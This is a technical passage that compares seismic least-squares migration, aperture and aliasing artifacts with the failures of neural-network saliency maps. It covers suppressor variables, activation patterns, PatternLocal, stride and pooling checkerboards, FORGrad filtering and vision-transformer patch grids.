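In a real survey, the point-spread function also extends sideways, and its shape varies by location with the rock above and the layout of shots and receivers. *Accelerating seismic inversion and uncertainty quantification with efficient high-rank Hessian approximations* (2025) finds that reflected waves give compact point-spread functions, while effects on transmitted waves spread much further. Those wider effects are mostly shallow and low-frequency, so filtering out low frequencies makes the remaining blur easier to handle.

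### Least-squares migration

Least-squares migration looks for the reflectivity whose simulated echoes best match the recorded ones. It minimises $\tfrac12\lVert Lm-d\rVert^2$, and the solution is

$$\hat m = (L^\top L)^{-1} L^\top d,$$

provided the inverse exists. In the example with one reflector and no noise, the inverse removes all four false events and returns a single spike of height 1. Nemeth, Wu and Schuster (1999), in *Least-squares migration of incomplete reflection data*, used the approach to reduce the artifacts that gaps in the recording leave in a migrated image.

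An image of a million points has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so processors approximate the inverse. *Back-Propagating into the Future*, an industry newsletter by Long, describes two ways of doing so. The first works on the data, starting by migrating the recorded traces to form an image. It then simulates traces from the image, subtracts them from the recorded ones, migrates the difference and adds the result to the image, repeating these steps until the simulated traces fit the recorded ones. According to *Least-Squares Migration*, a set of course slides, each round requires one simulation and one migration.

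The other way works on the image. Processors place a grid of point scatterers in the velocity model, simulate their echoes and migrate them. This gives a sample of the point-spread functions, which they use to sharpen the migrated image, as astronomers sharpen a photograph using the blurred image of a star. A sample is enough because neighbouring points blur in nearly the same way, as *A comparative study of data- and image- domain LSRTM under velocity-impedance parametrization* (2025) shows on migrated scatterers. Without scatterers, processors can instead simulate data from the migrated image, migrate those data, and look for a filter that turns the second image back into the first. *Robust Full Waveform Inversion with deep Hessian deblurring* (2024) describes such filters and trains a neural network to do the same.

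Researchers are still developing inverses that take less computation. *Dual Reverse Time Migration* (2026) corrects the data rather than the image. Its algorithm correlates the simulated responses of every pair of receivers, puts the results in one matrix per frequency, and inverts those much smaller matrices.

### What least squares cannot restore

The pulse $(-0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$ is symmetric and its samples add up to zero. A stretch of reflectivity that is constant or increases steadily with depth therefore produces no echo except at its ends. If $L$ maps some part of $m$ to zero, the data are the same whether or not the model includes that part. The usual least-squares solution has the least energy, so it leaves that part out.

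Slow variations do reach the data, but only faintly. A variation in reflectivity that repeats every 20 samples arrives in the trace at 4.9 per cent of its original strength. To restore it, the inverse has to multiply by about 20, and it multiplies the noise at that frequency by the same factor. Shoja, van der Neut and Wapenaar (2022), in *Target-oriented least-squares reverse-time migration using Marchenko double-focusing*, give the standard remedy, which adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the diagonal of the Hessian:

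$$\hat m = (L^\top L + \epsilon I)^{-1} L^\top d.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the solution recovers 91 per cent of a variation that repeats every four samples, 46 per cent of one that repeats every eight, and 2 per cent of one that repeats every 20. It amplifies noise by at most a factor of 1.6. Stopping the iterations early has a similar effect. Ten iterations of plain gradient descent with a step of 0.25 recover 94 per cent of the four-sample variation and 20 per cent of the eight-sample one. Some blur always remains, and the processor decides how much by choosing $\epsilon$ or the number of iterations.

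Least squares also does not correct errors in $L$. The standard operator assumes that each wave reflects only once, so the inversion can fit an echo that bounced between shallow layers only by adding a false reflector deeper down. Fitting the data more closely then sharpens the false reflector. Shoja and colleagues reduce these artifacts by using the surface recordings to compute the data that sources and receivers below the shallow layers would have produced. Their method still needs a smooth velocity model. Long notes that widely used forms of least-squares migration do not update the velocity model, so any errors in it remain.

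### An input with no signal in it

In attribution, the gradient can highlight an input that contains no signal at all, even though the software computes the gradient exactly. The suppressor variable in the earlier example is the simplest case. With $d$ now standing for the disturbance that the model has to remove, the two inputs are

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The model computes $x_1 - x_2$. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so both inputs are equally bright in a saliency map, although $x_2$ contains nothing about the signal $s$.

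Suppressors are common in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model diagnoses the disease better if it first subtracts the value expected for the patient's age. A saliency map of the model then highlights age, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. In a photograph, a patch of background can be a suppressor if a network uses it to correct for the lighting.

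A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. If the second input records the disturbance at a tenth of its strength, $x_2 = 0.1d$, the model has to compute $x_1 - 10x_2$, and the signal-free input appears ten times as bright as $x_1$. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) derive the general formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. In this formula, the weight grows without limit as the disturbance in $x_2$ gets weaker.

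Other attribution methods have the same problem. In the original example with $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give 4 to the first input and $-3$ to the second. Haufe and colleagues list many other methods that credit suppressors. These methods include LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input, and SHAP, which estimates each input's average contribution across different combinations of inputs.

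A correction for linear models dates from 2014, when Haufe and several co-authors proposed replacing the weights with what they called the activation pattern. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate it. For a model with weights $w$ and a single output, the pattern is proportional to

$$a = \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. If $s$ and $d$ both have a variance of 1, then $x_1$ has a variance of 2, $x_2$ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is

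$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor, $x_2$, has a zero entry in the pattern. Each entry is the covariance of one input with the model's output, which here is $s$, and $x_2$ does not vary with $s$.

### Opposite corrections

Least-squares migration multiplies by an inverse matrix, and Haufe's pattern multiplies by the matrix itself. Ordinary linear regression shows why. Put the training examples in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their targets in a list $y$, with every input averaging zero. Training by least squares then gives the weights

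$$w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

which is the formula for least-squares migration with $X$ in place of $L$ and $y$ in place of $d$. The covariance matrix is $X^\top X$ divided by the number of examples. Multiplying the weights by it cancels the inverse and leaves $X^\top y$, up to the same division.

Four training examples are enough to check this. Let $s$ and $d$ take every combination of the values 1 and $-1$, so that $x_1$ is 2, 0, 0 and $-2$, $x_2$ is 1, $-1$, 1 and $-1$, and the target is 1, 1, $-1$ and $-1$. Multiplying each input by the target and averaging gives the pattern $(1, 0)$. Applying the inverse covariance matrix to the pattern gives the gradient $(1, -1)$.

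| | Seismic imaging | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint only | $L^\top d$, the migrated image | $X^\top y$, the pattern |
| Adjoint, then inverse | $(L^\top L)^{-1}L^\top d$, the least-squares image | $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, the weights |
| What people usually look at | The migrated image | The weights, as a gradient map |
| Correction | Apply the inverse | Remove the inverse |

A saliency map is an adjoint, because backpropagation applies the transpose of the network. But the network has learned to undo the process that mixed signal and disturbance in its inputs, so its gradient is an inverse filter. The gradient shows how to extract the signal, and people misread it as showing where the signal is. A migrated image has the opposite defect, because migration has not yet inverted the process that produced the data.

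Seismic processing has inverse filters too, and they contain suppressors. Suppose a source sends out a pulse of 1 followed by $-0.5$. The sample at time $t$ is then $d_t = m_t - 0.5\,m_{t-1}$, and the filter that recovers the reflectivity is

$$m_t = d_t + 0.5\,d_{t-1} + 0.25\,d_{t-2} + \dots$$

The samples before time $t$ contain no echo from the reflector at $t$. The filter uses them only to subtract what earlier reflectors have added to $d_t$. A plot of the filter's weights would highlight all of these samples, but geophysicists plot its output instead, so they don't mistake the samples for reflectors.

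The pattern blurs because it is an adjoint without an inverse. Suppose three neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, and the target depends only on the middle one. The trained weights are $(0, 1, 0)$ and the pattern is $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$. The outer pixels partly predict the target, so they belong in a map of where information about the target lies. But the model ignores them, so they are method artifacts for a reader who treats the pattern as a map of what the model depends on. Read that way, the pattern contains the kind of error that least-squares migration removes.

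### Tests with planted suppressors

Wilming and colleagues tested the pattern on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal was two blobs on the left side and the disturbance was two blobs along the top, so they overlapped in the upper left corner. The upper right corner contained only disturbance and correlated noise. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 datasets and measured how well each map separated signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal level, the pattern came close to 1, while LIME and two methods that shuffle one input at a time levelled off at around 0.6. Some methods gave more weight to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the signal appeared without the disturbance.

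The linear setting favours the pattern, which has an exact justification there. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to neural networks and nonlinear problems. Their images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. A classifier has to distinguish T shapes from L shapes, in four versions of the task:

- In the linear version, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right.
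- In the multiplicative version, the shapes stay in the same places but scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the XOR version, both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign.
- In the moving version, one shape appears at a random position and in a random orientation.

Each version comes with three backgrounds: white noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Pixels in white noise are unrelated to each other, so the pixels around a tetromino don't help a network estimate the background under it. Smoothed noise changes slowly across the image, so a network can use the surrounding pixels, called suppressors, to estimate the background under the shape and subtract it. The classifiers' accuracy suggests that they benefited from suppressors. In the linear version, a linear classifier was right 89.7 per cent of the time on white noise and 100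 per cent on smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter on smoothed noise.

Clark and colleagues compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that don't depend on the network, such as random values and the output of an edge detector. One score is the share of a map's total brightness that falls on the tetromino. Another measures how far the brightness would have to move to cover the tetromino evenly.

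No method came first in every setting, and most scored lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, especially for the moving shapes. On smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, which only marks edges, beat nearly every attribution method in the moving and XOR versions. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which carry patterns instead of weights back through the layers of a network, did well in the linear version and best of all in XOR, but poorly when the shapes moved. LIME failed in almost every setting at this image size. Photographic backgrounds also gave noisy maps, more so for fully connected networks than for convolutional ones.

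These results have two weaknesses. First, in three of the four versions, the researchers used a different signal strength for each background, so suppressors may not be the only cause of the drop from white to smoothed noise. The XOR version used the same strength for both. Second, an edge detector can score well without any information about the network, so a high score does not show that a map describes what the network does. Clark and colleagues themselves advise caution about the moving version, where the tetrominoes stand out strongly.

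### PatternLocal

A deep network has a different gradient at every image, so multiplying by one covariance matrix no longer works for all of them. Gjølbye and colleagues adapt the pattern in a method called PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near one image by a linear model with weights $w$, using LIME or a similar method. It then takes real training images, gives more weight to those close to that image, and computes the covariance of each input with the linear model's output.

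The PatternLocal paper gives an example with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise and the class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, whose gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the largest value goes to the suppressor $x_3$, which contains only noise. PatternLocal gives a result proportional to $(-1, 2, 0)$.

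The suppressor's value is exactly zero only if the method gives nearly equal weight to the whole dataset, because the proof uses the covariances of all the data, and selecting nearby examples changes them. With unit variances and a Gaussian weighting whose standard deviation is also 1, the same calculation gives values proportional to $(-0.25, 0.75, 0.5)$, so the suppressor, at 0.5, is still two thirds as bright as the strongest input. A narrow neighbourhood follows the network more closely, but the suppressor partly reappears in the map.

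On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR and moving versions, except on moving shapes over smoothed noise, where the edge detectors did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tested suppressors more cleanly than the original benchmark did, by keeping the signal strength in the XOR version fixed while gradually replacing white noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same.

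In their second test, a network had to distinguish round from irregular artificial lesions added to brain scans of healthy adults. PatternLocal and LIME worked with superpixels, small patches of similar pixels. The table gives the average distance a map's brightness would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest distance in the image, and the share of brightness outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The last two columns count only the parts of each map brighter than 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.

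| Method | Distance, whole map | Share outside, whole map | Distance, above 0.9 | Share outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.167 | 0.803 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| DeepLift | 0.103 | 0.897 | 0.171 | 0.569 |
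| GradientShap | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

DeepLift and GradientShap, like Integrated Gradients, compare the image with reference inputs. The Sobel filter is another edge detector. Over whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than every other method except LIME. When only the brightest parts of the maps were compared, it had the shortest distance, but 83 per cent of its brightness lay outside the lesions, against 54 per cent for Integrated Gradients. The figures for Integrated Gradients varied greatly from scan to scan. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

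Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods on validation images for which they knew the correct answers. PatternLocal had four adjustable settings, while the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had none. A user with real photographs has no correct answers to tune against, so PatternLocal may do less well in practice. It also needs training images that line up with one another, so it suits brain scans better than holiday photographs.

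### Does the model use the suppressor?

One can object to counting suppressors as errors because the model $x_1 - x_2$ does use $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1, as the gradient predicts. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and setting $x_1$ to zero raises it to 2. On this view, the gradient map is faithful to the model, and only the reader's interpretation is wrong.

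Haufe and colleagues reply that "using" an input has no single meaning. If the disturbance grows by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The output is statistically independent of $x_2$, because the model has learned to be unaffected by the disturbance. Someone who edits $x_2$ alone would therefore conclude that it matters, while someone who only observes how the inputs and output vary would conclude that it doesn't. Tests that delete an input and measure the drop in performance also edit the input, so they reward maps that highlight suppressors and cannot settle the dispute. For this reason, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) reject such tests as a primary measure in *EXACT*, a proposed platform for comparing attribution methods.

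They also argue that weights have no fixed meaning without the data. Suppose a company's profit is its income $x_1$ minus its costs $x_2$, which vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The model is again $x_1 - x_2$, with gradient $(1, -1)$, but now both inputs contain information about the target, and the pattern is also $(1, -1)$. A method that uses only the model cannot distinguish this case from the previous one.

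If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, a regulator needs to know whether the model favors applicants of one sex or is removing the effect of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues' argument shows that a gradient map does not answer this question, because it looks the same in both cases. They accept that an engineer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know about every input the model uses, including suppressors, and their argument does not rule out using gradients for that purpose.

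They propose a minimum requirement for the other purposes, which is that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the target. Taken literally, this excludes too much. In the example with the sign of $s_1 s_2$, knowing only $s_1$, $x_1$ or $x_2$ does not help to predict the class. The requirement would rule out all three inputs, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ together contain a good deal of information about the class. XAI-TRIS avoids this by also accepting pixels that determine the class by construction. That works for tetrominoes because the researchers drew them, but nobody knows which pixels those are in a photograph or a seismic section.

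## Limited coverage, coarse sampling and pooling

Least-squares migration cannot restore information that a survey did not record. Surveys cover a limited area with stations spaced some distance apart, and both limits can create false reflectors in an image. Similarly, many neural-network layers compute an output only at every second position or keep only the largest of several values, and the backward pass then leaves a fine grid on the saliency map.

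### Where the sum stops

Kirchhoff migration adds up samples along a hyperbola that has no end, but the sum has to stop at the last station. Processors often stop it earlier by limiting the aperture, the stretch of surface that contributes to each image point. Hertweck, Jäger and colleagues explain in *Aperture effects in 2.5-D Kirchhoff migration* that a smaller aperture takes less computing, collects less noise, and leaves out the steep outer parts of the hyperbola, where widely spaced stations cause problems.

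Their test case has a flat reflector 1,000 m down, in rock with a wave speed of 2,000 m/s, and an aperture of 800 m to either side. Every station records the echo at one second. The hyperbola for an image point at 900 m, where there is no reflector, starts at 0.9 seconds, crosses the echo 436 m to either side and continues to later times. It passes completely through the pulse, so the positive and negative samples cancel. The hyperbola for a point at 600 m reaches one second exactly 800 m away, where the sum stops. It ends inside the pulse, so the cancellation is incomplete, and the remainder forms a false reflector at about 600 m, parallel to the real one. A wider aperture moves the false reflector further from the real one and eventually out of the image.

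The end of the survey produces the migration smile. The points whose hyperbolas cross the echo at the last station lie on a semicircle of radius 1,000 m around that station, and for each of them the sum ends inside the pulse. The two halves of the smile have opposite signs because the survey covers one part of the hyperbola for a point on one side and the remaining part for its mirror image on the other. The complete sum would be zero, so the sums over the two parts are equal and opposite. Hertweck and colleagues measured the amplitudes on both sides and found that they added up to roughly zero.

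A reflector that really ends in the ground leaves no such smile. Its end scatters waves, so the echo fades out over many traces, and migration gathers the scattered waves back into the end point. Processors imitate this gradual fade by tapering the weights in the sum to zero. In the test case, keeping full weight out to 320 m and tapering to zero at 458 m, with a similar taper at the end of the data, removed almost all of both artifacts. A shorter taper left them visible, and a longer one weakened the real reflector near the end of the survey.

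A narrow aperture also distorts real layers. A Stanford tutorial page, *Aperture width*, compares images of a dipping reflector made with apertures of 25 and 5 traces to either side. The 5-trace aperture leaves the reflector too long and not steep enough.

A narrow migration aperture can even produce layers from data without any echoes. Yilmaz migrated a section of pure noise, unrelated from trace to trace, with several apertures. At 60 traces, nearly horizontal events appeared in the deeper part of the image, and they gradually disappeared as the aperture grew. They appear because the middle of a deep hyperbola is almost flat. Suppose the traces are 25 m apart, the wave speed is 3,000 m/s and the image point lies at three seconds. Over the 750 m to either side, the hyperbola drops by only 0.041 seconds, less than one cycle of a 20-hertz wave. An image point ten traces further along uses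 50 of the same 60 traces, at times that differ by at most 0.023 seconds. Its value is therefore similar, and a row of similar values looks like a layer. With 240 traces, the times at the outermost shared traces differ by 0.09 seconds, almost two cycles, so the values are less similar.

### Aliasing

The spacing of the stations limits how steep a layer a survey can record correctly. Suppose a layer dips at an angle $\theta$ and the source and receiver move together by $\Delta x$ between recordings. The distance to the layer changes by $\Delta x \sin\theta$, so the echo shifts by $2\Delta x \sin\theta / v$. Once this shift exceeds half a cycle, the samples fit a smaller shift in the opposite direction just as well. Setting the shift equal to half a cycle, $1/(2f)$, gives the highest safe frequency, which Primer Computational Mathematics' *Spatial Aliasing* states as

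$$f = \frac{v}{4\,\Delta x\,\sin\theta}.$$

At 3,000 m/s, with a spacing of 25 m and a dip of 30 degrees, the limit is $3000/(4 \times 25 \times 0.5) = 60$ hertz. An 80-hertz component of the same echo shifts by two thirds of a cycle from one position to the next. Its samples are identical to those of a wave that shifts by a third of a cycle the other way, as it would from a layer dipping at about 14.5 degrees in the opposite direction. Migration puts this component in the wrong place but images the lower frequencies correctly. Bancroft (1995) warns in *Aliasing in prestack migration* that the result may look like noise or like a coherent event that doesn't exist.

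Halving the spacing between stations doubles the limit, but the extra stations cost money. According to Yilmaz's *Trace interpolation*, in surveys that cover an area, the spacing across the recording lines can be four times the spacing along them. In the example, that would be 100 m, which would lower the limit to 15 hertz.

Aliasing can arise in the migration itself even when the recorded layers are flat, because the hyperbola has steep flanks of its own. If it moves by more than half a cycle between neighbouring traces, the samples along it no longer cancel properly. Zhan and Schuster (2012), in *Anti-aliasing Filter for Reverse-time Migration*, describe the usual remedy, which is to filter out all frequencies above

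$$f_{\text{cut}} = \frac{1}{2\,\Delta x\,|dt/dx|}$$

wherever the slope of the curve is $dt/dx$. The flat top of the hyperbola keeps its high frequencies and the flanks lose theirs.

A version of this filter for RTM was tested on a synthetic model with a fan of dipping layers. The test used 51 shots, traces every 40 m, a background speed of 2,000 m/s and a pulse strongest at 15 hertz. The time from an image point to a receiver can change by at most 0.02 seconds between neighbouring traces, so the filter's lowest cut-off is 25 hertz. At that frequency the pulse still has nearly half its peak strength, and the unfiltered images contained visible aliasing artifacts. The filter largely removed them, but it requires extra computing, and steep layers lose detail because their echoes lie along the flanks.

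### The acquisition footprint

The layout of a survey can leave a pattern on the image even without aliasing. On land, crews usually place receivers along parallel lines and fire shots along other lines that cross them. The fold and the distances between sources and receivers then vary at regular intervals across the survey area, and so does the brightness of the image. Geophysicists call this pattern the acquisition footprint. It is easiest to see on a horizontal slice, where it appears as stripes or a grid with the same spacing as the survey lines.

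If a plain sum contains 30 traces at one point and 24 at the next, a uniform reflector looks 25 per cent brighter at the first point. This is Claerbout's binning problem again, in which an adjoint adds up readings without dividing by their number. Dividing by the fold, the number of traces summed, removes the difference in this simple case. In practice the points also combine traces from different distances and directions, and their noise cancels to different degrees, so part of the footprint usually survives. Zhan and Schuster's migration formula has an adjustable weight at each image point, which can compensate for the footprint among other things.

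### Strides and pooling

A network layer can have uneven fold too. Take a filter of width 3 that moves along a line of pixels in steps of 2, with all weights equal to 1. The first output is the sum of pixels 0, 1 and 2, the second is the sum of pixels 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The step is called the stride. Away from the ends, every even pixel contributes to two outputs and every odd pixel to one. If each output sends back a gradient of 1, the pixels receive 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, and the gradient is

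$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\\4&2&4&2\\2&1&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pixels with the largest gradient get four times as much as those with the smallest, whatever the photograph contains. With a second layer of the same kind, the gradient along a line becomes 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels, and the largest ratio in two dimensions rises to 9 to 1.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the checkerboards in images made by neural networks to this kind of overlap. Such networks enlarge a small image step by step, often with transposed convolutions, the same operation as the backward pass of an ordinary convolution. The checkerboards appeared before any training and disappeared when the researchers enlarged the image by copying pixels and then convolved it. A filter width that is a multiple of the stride makes the overlap even, but networks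 trained with such filters often learned weights that produced similar, milder patterns.

Mathematically, this is aliasing in reverse. Keeping every second number turns the alternating list $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ into $(1, 1)$, so a rapid variation looks like a constant. The adjoint puts zeros in the gaps and turns $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which is a constant of one half plus an alternation between plus and minus one half. This adds a fine grid to a smooth signal passing back from the later layers to the pixels. Migration from widely spaced stations includes the same step, since it treats the missing stations as if they had recorded zeros. Blurring before subsampling helps in both the forward and backward directions. With the weights $\tfrac14, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$, the backward pass turns $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ into one half everywhere, apart from the ends.

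Max-pooling adds a less regular pattern. A common version divides the grid of values into 2-by-2 blocks and passes on only the largest value in each. During backpropagation, the position that held the largest value receives the whole gradient and the other three receive none. Which position holds the largest value depends on the image. Average pooling gives each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient.

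Migration smiles have no such close counterpart in a network. They arise when the sum along a hyperbola lacks the distant samples that would complete a cancellation. A network's filters have a fixed width, and training fits the weights to that width, so their sums are not truncated versions of longer ones. Image borders do resemble the thinly covered edge of a survey. With a 3-by-3 filter, a stride of 1 and a one-pixel border of zeros around the image, an interior pixel contributes to nine outputs and a corner pixel to four.

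### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured how much fine-grained variation the gradient contains at each layer of ResNet50, a convolutional network. The amount jumped at each reduction in resolution and stayed fairly level in between. An untrained copy of the network showed much the same pattern, so training was not the cause. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling greatly reduced the jumps. Results were similar in VGG-16, where max-pooling with a stride of 1 produced less fine-grained variation than a stride of 2, while increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

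Their remedy, FORGrad, is a low-pass filter. It splits the gradient into waves of different lengths, removes the short ones, and computes the attribution map from what remains. For each network and attribution method, the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best faithfulness score on 1,280 photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others. The faithfulness score is the average class probability as pixels are added to an empty image, starting with those the map marks as most important, minus the average as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order. The first average is higher when the probability rises quickly.

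| Method | ResNet50, before and after | ConvNeXt, before and after | Vision transformer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18, 0.27 | −0.01, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20, 0.26 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31, 0.34 | −0.02, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24, 0.31 | 0.11, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23, 0.37 | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.11, 0.17 |
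| VarGrad | 0.36, 0.35 | −0.09, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.15 |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and VarGrad maps how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image. On ResNet50, RISE had the best score without any filter, 0.41. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the output. It took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered plain gradient took less than one second.

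FORGrad improved most methods, but the paper overstates this by saying it does so consistently. Integrated Gradients got worse on ConvNeXt, and VarGrad got slightly worse on two networks. The gain also depends on how the experiment fills in missing pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead of a constant value on ResNet50, the gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 for SmoothGrad and from 0.07 to 0.01 for Integrated Gradients, while the plain gradient kept its gain. A second score, which measures how closely the drop in output matches the map when random sets of pixels are hidden, hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the score, on which random speckle reached 0.31 and random smooth blobs only 0.14.

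*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also says that pooling spoils the gradient maps of convolutional networks, and includes FORGrad among the methods it compares.

### Patch grids in vision transformers

The filter helped the vision transformer least on the plain gradient. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same matrix $W$ to obtain a list of numbers called a token. All later layers work on tokens. If $g_p$ is the gradient for the token of patch $p$, the gradient for the pixels of that patch is

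$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p} = W^\top g_p.$$

Every pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so the fold is even and the map has no 4-to-1 checkerboard. But every patch of the map is a mixture of the same small templates, the rows of $W$, and the mixtures need not match where two patches meet. The map can therefore have a texture that repeats every 16 pixels, with breaks at the patch boundaries.

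Other network designs produce different grid patterns. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. In three of the transformers, the last layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM enlarges this grid 32 times to cover the image, so the cells appear as square blocks. One of the three, Swin, computes attention within small, shifted windows. These do not seem to cause the blocks, because the other two have no shifted windows and show the blocks just as clearly. Swin's plain gradient maps do have a finer texture that follows the windows, but the researchers saw this by eye and did not measure it.

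The tokens also carry artifacts. *ElasticDino* (2026) examined areas of nearly constant colour, where a transformer's internal features should hardly vary, and found strong variations tied to position. These variations followed similar directions in different channels (the separate numbers that make up a token), so adding channels together, as Grad-CAM does, is unlikely to cancel them.

Shifting the patch grid can weaken these patterns. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a classifier for chest X-rays that scores each patch separately, shifts the image by a few pixels at a time and averages the resulting maps, which makes them less blocky. With 16-pixel patches, this takes 16 maps for shifts of 4 pixels and 256 for shifts of one pixel. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same idea to an unchanged network's predictions rather than its maps.

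### The grid as a property of the network

Some of these patterns accurately show that the network is more sensitive to some pixels than to others. In the example with filter width 3 and stride 2, raising a pixel marked 4 by one unit raises the sum of the outputs by four, and raising a pixel marked 1 raises it by one, so the gradient is exact. Odena and colleagues also describe the pattern as a difference in sensitivity, and add that there is "no good reason" for it.

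Experiments on vision transformers support the view that a patch grid in a saliency map can point to a real weakness in the model. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) gave image encoders pictures of coloured grids at a fixed size of 512 by 512 pixels and tested how well a simple readout could recover the cells from the encoder's output. Accuracy fell as the grids became denser, and cells inside a 16-pixel patch were easier to recover than cells that a patch boundary cut through. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) placed the same content at different positions in a background and found that the encoder's representations still differed by position in its last layers.

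The grid is hard to classify as either a method artifact or a feature the network uses. The map is correct because the score does depend on the favoured pixels, but an untrained network favours them too, so the preference was not learned. Whether to treat the grid as an artifact depends on what the reader wants from the map. Someone studying how tiny changes to single pixels affect the score needs the grid, but it doesn't help show which part of the dog matters, because it stays in place when the dog moves. To remove it, the reader can shift the image by zero or one pixel along each axis, shift the four resulting maps back, and average them. The values 4, 2, 2 and 1 then all become 2.25, while anything that moves with the dog remains.

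Geophysicists don't face this choice, because a seismic image is supposed to show the rock. The acquisition footprint also correctly records where the survey was more sensitive, but they can remove it without losing anything they wanted to see.

A low-pass filter removes real detail along with the grid. Suppose part of a network detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. The gradient is then $+1$ at one pixel and $-1$ at the other, and averaging the two gives zero, although the score depends on both. A fault detector that looks for breaks in reflectors may well compute many such differences. Muzellec and colleagues found that the best cut-off for one method on ResNet50 was ten cycles per image. In an image 224 pixels wide, this removes wavelengths shorter than about 22 pixels, which leaves the map too coarse to show fur, thin lines or the exact course of a fault.

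Muzellec and colleagues argue that the discarded part contains little information. When they used the filtered gradient to predict how a small change in the image affects the output, the error was close to that of the full gradient and well below that of shuffled or random gradients. But the result depends on the kind of change. In the one-dimensional example, filtering turns the gradient $(2, 1, 2, 1)$ into $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$. If all four pixels rise by 1, both gradients correctly predict a rise of 6. If the pixels change by $+1, -1, +1, -1$, the output rises by 2, but the filtered gradient predicts no change.

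Some networks also seem to rely more on fine detail than others. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) built an attribution method that alters the coarse and fine components of an image separately. The method scored best on three of five networks when it gave more weight to the coarse components, and on the other two when it gave more weight to the fine ones. This evidence is indirect because the method filters the image, not the gradient. They judged the method mainly by the experiment that adds pixels, and maps that scored better there were not reliably closer to the labelled object. FORGrad's cut-offs depend on the same kind of score.

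The seismic filter is more selective. Its cut-off is determined by the trace spacing and the slope of the curve, so it removes high frequencies only where they would cause artifacts. The periods to filter from a saliency map can similarly be worked out from the network's layout. A stride of 2 produces a grid with a period of two pixels, and a patch size of 16 produces one with a period of 16 pixels and fractions of that length. A filter aimed at those periods would preserve most other fine detail, though it could not remove the irregular noise from max-pooling.

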